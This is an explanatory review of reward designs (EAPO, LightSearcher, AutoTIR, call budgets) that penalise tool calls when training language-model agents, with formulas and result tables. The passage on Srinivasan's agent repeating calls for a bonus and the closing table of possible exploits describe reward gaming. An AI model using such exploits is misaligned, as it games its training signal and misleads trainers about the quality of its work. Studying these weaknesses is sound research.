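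An average over all questions would hide this pattern and can also mislead in comparisons between models. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), the strongest agents reason longer and make fewer calls, over 70% of which succeed. The small models that Choi and colleagues trained also learned to avoid tools, but they had not learned to use them well.

### Two explanations and two interventions

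Zeng and colleagues first proposed that models underestimate what they know. To correct this, they collected pairs of correct solutions to the same GSM8K question, one with few or no tool calls and one with many. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the solution with fewer calls more likely relative to the other. Calls fell by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use tools, but by only 22.7% in Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy rose by about 3% and 1%, respectively, although Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 43.3% to 33.3%.

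This intervention does not confirm the explanation, because it directly favours solutions with fewer calls and would reduce calls whatever their cause. The experiments also measured only the models' behaviour, not their estimates of their chance of success.

The second explanation is that a success reward encourages extra calls because it doesn't penalize them. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics with only a success reward, its calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. In other success-only runs, tool use almost disappeared, but this model had first learned to use the interpreter from worked examples. Some of the extra calls were probably useful, since the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 40.0%, compared with 10.4% for the original model.

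To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues continued training with 0.05 deducted from the reward for each call in a correct attempt. The 7B model's average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32B model's average fell from 2.8 to 1.1 calls, and its accuracy rose slightly. However, an appendix reports between 4.7 and 5.1 calls for the 7B model under the same kind of reward with different group sizes and sampling temperatures, and the paper does not explain why these numbers are higher.

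### What a single charge can and cannot do

The "balanced" reward of Zeng and colleagues subtracts a fixed penalty for each tool call, but only when the answer is correct. If every call uses the same resources and every correct answer is worth the same, a fixed penalty equal to the value of those resources makes the right policy optimal, and no adaptive penalty can do better.

Srinivasan's *Learning When to Use Tools*, a student project for a Stanford course, tests penalties for tool calls in a synthetic environment. The agent was a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. Without a tool, it could solve easy, medium and hard tasks 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and with the right tool almost always. Srinivasan scored the agent by its accuracy minus 0.1 per call and trained it with seven different penalties. It scored highest when the training penalty was 0.10, the same as the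 deduction in the score. As the penalty rose, the agent stopped calling tools on easy tasks first, then on medium ones and finally on hard ones. Its input included each task's difficulty, which a language model has to work out for itself.

Trainers often want a language model to make no tool calls on questions it can answer reliably alone, and as many as necessary on the rest. A fixed penalty per call can't always achieve this. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, one call raises success on an easy question from 90% to 97%, and ten calls raise success on a hard question from 5% to 45%. The gain per call is 7 points on the easy question and 4 on the hard one. The penalty must be above 0.07 to discourage the easy call but below 0.04 to preserve the hard ones, so no single penalty can do both. A penalty of 0.05 would still favor the call on the easy question and would discourage the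 ten calls on the hard one.

Penalizing tool use only in correct attempts helps, because the model is then penalized less often on hard questions. In this example, any penalty between about 0.073 and 0.088 would give the desired result on both, but a trainer would have to find this narrow range. A fixed penalty also applies early in training, which makes the model more likely to drop a tool before learning to use it well.

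A bonus for each suitable tool call can teach an agent to repeat calls unnecessarily. When Srinivasan gave a reward of 0.1 for each such call and deducted 0.01 per step, the agent averaged 8.1 calls per episode, with a limit of ten steps. Each repeat added a net 0.09 to its reward, and no later deduction cancelled the gain. The agent's accuracy was 98%, but its score after penalties was 0.17, compared with 0.87 under a plain success reward. The project's measure of unnecessary calls was zero despite the repeats.

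### Charging more on easier questions

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, adjust the charge to each question's difficulty. Their method, EAPO, makes 16 attempts per question and disables the tools in at least two of them. Without these attempts, a group may contain no evidence that the model could have managed alone. Let c be the number of calls in an attempt and c_min the smallest number in any correct attempt in the group. The attempt's efficiency is

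ε = exp(−β × (c − c_min))

where β sets the strength of the charge. Attempts without calls always have an efficiency of 1. If d is the share of attempts that failed, the original reward R becomes

[d + (1 − d) × ε] × R

The table gives the new reward for a correct attempt when β = 1 and at least one attempt succeeded without a call.

| Correct attempts in the group | No calls | One call | Two calls |
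|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 16 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 2 of 16 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

If only attempts with calls succeed, c_min is at least 1, so the first call is not penalized. If no attempt succeeds, d = 1 and calls have no effect on the reward, so the penalty cannot dominate the training signal. However, a lucky guess can make the penalty too high. If the model guesses right 10% of the time without a tool, at least one attempt will succeed in 19% of groups with two tool-free attempts. Correct attempts that needed the tool then lose reward.

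The next table gives averages over five mathematics tests and four sets of factual questions.

| Model | Score, GRPO | Score, EAPO | Calls, GRPO | Calls, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.9 | 49.6 | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2 | 58.2 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 53.8 | 1.97 | 1.49 |

Tool calls fell by 18% in both Qwen models and by 25% in Llama. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy improved by 7% to 10%, but these are relative gains, equal to about four or five percentage points.

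For the 7B model, the whole reduction came from factual questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics, calls rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The model made about one call per question on both GSM8K and the much harder AIME 2024, although the original model solved 90.2% of GSM8K without tools. It therefore did not learn to solve easy mathematics problems without the interpreter.

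When Chen and colleagues varied β, a moderate penalty on tool calls improved accuracy and a very large one reduced it. β made little difference in roughly the first 25 steps, as expected from the formula when most attempts fail. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, removing the penalty raised the average number of tool calls from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 54.1 to 51.2. EAPO also gives some tokens more weight depending on the model's confidence. Removing this weighting lowered F1 to 51.4, so the penalty is not the only source of EAPO's gain over GRPO.

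### Charging calls beyond the record

EAPO compares attempts only within one group. If every correct attempt makes three calls where one would do, the charge disappears. Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, instead record the fewest searches, n, that have ever produced a correct answer to each training question. An attempt with m searches and an F1 score of at least 0.8 earns

0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × exp(−0.75 × max(0, m − n))

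Below 0.8, the second term is zero. A perfect answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the record for fewest searches, 0.74 with one extra search and 0.61 with two. The reward does not penalize searches in failed attempts, so the model can search freely on questions it has not yet solved.

The record can only fall, so one lucky guess can lower it permanently. Lan and colleagues make 120 attempts per question over all of training. If 12 of those skip the search and each has a 5% chance of guessing right, there is a 46% chance that at least one does and sets the record to zero.

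LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, which doesn't penalize searches, at similar accuracy over four sets of questions. But LightSearcher also adds to its training prompts an example of a successful attempt and advice that a language model derives from good and bad attempts. The table shows the effects of the penalty and the prompt additions separately on HotpotQA.

| Charge for extra searches | Advice and example | F1 | Searches |
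|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| Yes | No | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| No | Yes | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| Yes | Yes | 54.1 | 1.62 |

The search penalty alone halved the number of searches but lowered F1 by two points. With the advice and example added to the prompt, it cut searches by about a fifth and lowered F1 by only 0.4 points. The penalty therefore accounted for most of the reduction in searches, while the advice and example kept the answers accurate.

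### Using a tool label or a reference solution

*AutoTIR* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) penalises the wrong kind of tool instead of the number of calls. The reward weights the answer at 0.9 and the choice of tool at 0.1. On mathematics questions, the tool score is 1 for using the code interpreter and −1 for any search, and on factual questions it is the other way round. A correct answer therefore earns 1 with the right tool and 0.8 with the wrong one. On general instructions, the tool score is always 1.

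Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 62.6% to 58.2%, but lowered it by less than a point on GSM8K and HotpotQA. The reported ratios of correct answers to calls imply that AutoTIR made about 1.2 calls per question on GSM8K and 2.5 on AIME 2025. ToRL, an earlier method with only a code interpreter, made about 1.0 on GSM8K and 1.1 on AIME 2025. AutoTIR thus made more calls on harder questions, but it did not make fewer than ToRL on easy ones.

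For jobs with several steps, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, set a budget from the number of calls in a reference solution. Their reward gives credit for completing the reference steps, which on its own encourages extra calls, as the recall reward in *ASTRA* did. If the reference has n calls, the budget is

B = n + ⌈0.5 × n⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. An attempt with c calls then loses

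0.15 × 0.5 × max(0, c − B) / B

With four reference calls, up to six calls incur no penalty, and nine calls incur a total penalty of 0.0375. With one reference call, the penalty-free limit is two calls, and a third incurs the same penalty.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B without the extra allowance (B = n), and also without any penalty. The table gives the scores on three tool-use tests.

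| Charge | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with allowance | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Budget without allowance | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

Removing the allowance lowered scores by a total of about 9 points across the three tests, an average of about 3 points per test. The strict budget did worse than no charge on two of the tests, so a badly set charge may be worse than none. The evidence is weak because it comes from one model. Removing the allowance lowered that model's BFCL score by 6.6 points, but the score also fell by 6.4 points when a different teacher model generated the training data, and the paper describes that drop as within noise.

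### What the designs need to know and how a model could exploit them

All four designs check the model's result and need something more.

| Design | Additional information | Possible exploit |
|---|---|---|
| EAPO | Results of attempts without tools | Using equally many unnecessary calls in every attempt |
| LightSearcher | Fewest searches so far for each question | Accepting a slightly worse answer to save a search |
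| AutoTIR | The right kind of tool for each question | Repeating the approved tool |
| Call budget | A reference solution | Adding easy, valid calls up to the budget |

EAPO estimates difficulty from the model's own attempts, so it needs no extra labels. However, its formula is flawed because it also scales the reward of −1 for a badly formatted attempt, so extra tool calls make that penalty smaller.

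LightSearcher's reward can be exploited because of its threshold. An answer with an F1 score of 0.8 and the fewest searches on record earns 0.9, while a perfect answer with one extra search earns only 0.74.

AutoTIR labels each question by its subject, so a simple sum and a competition problem get the same label. A model that calls the interpreter for both gets the full tool score, no matter how many calls it makes.

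The call budget depends on a teacher model's solution, so any wasteful calls in that solution increase the budget. Another part of the reward averages the validity of all calls, so extra valid calls can reduce the effect of a failed one. If three of four calls succeed and one fails when executed, the average validity is about 0.92. Two more valid calls raise it to 0.94 without exceeding the budget.

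Rewards based on the number of calls have another weakness, since a model can make fewer calls by putting more work into each one. One long program that replaces five short ones counts as a single call, even if it takes just as long to run.

### Missing comparisons with a tuned fixed charge

None of the four papers on adaptive designs compares its method with a fixed per-call penalty tuned over several values. Chen and colleagues criticise OTC-PO but do not run it. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes OTC-PO as adding a penalty for tool use to the training objective. Lan and colleagues include a version of OTC, which searched less than LightSearcher but was less accurate. This single baseline does not show what a well-chosen fixed penalty could achieve. Wei and colleagues test their reward with and without the wrong-tool penalty, and Abdelaziz and colleagues compare only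 budgets and the absence of a per-call penalty.

Neither study of fixed penalties tests an adaptive one. Zeng and colleagues compare a penalty of 0.05 with a success reward, and Srinivasan tunes the penalty.

A fair comparison would train the same model with several fixed penalties for tool calls and plot accuracy against the number of calls, separately for easy and hard questions. An adaptive design would have to be more accurate than the fixed penalties at the same number of calls. Making fewer calls would not be enough, since raising a fixed penalty can also reduce calls.
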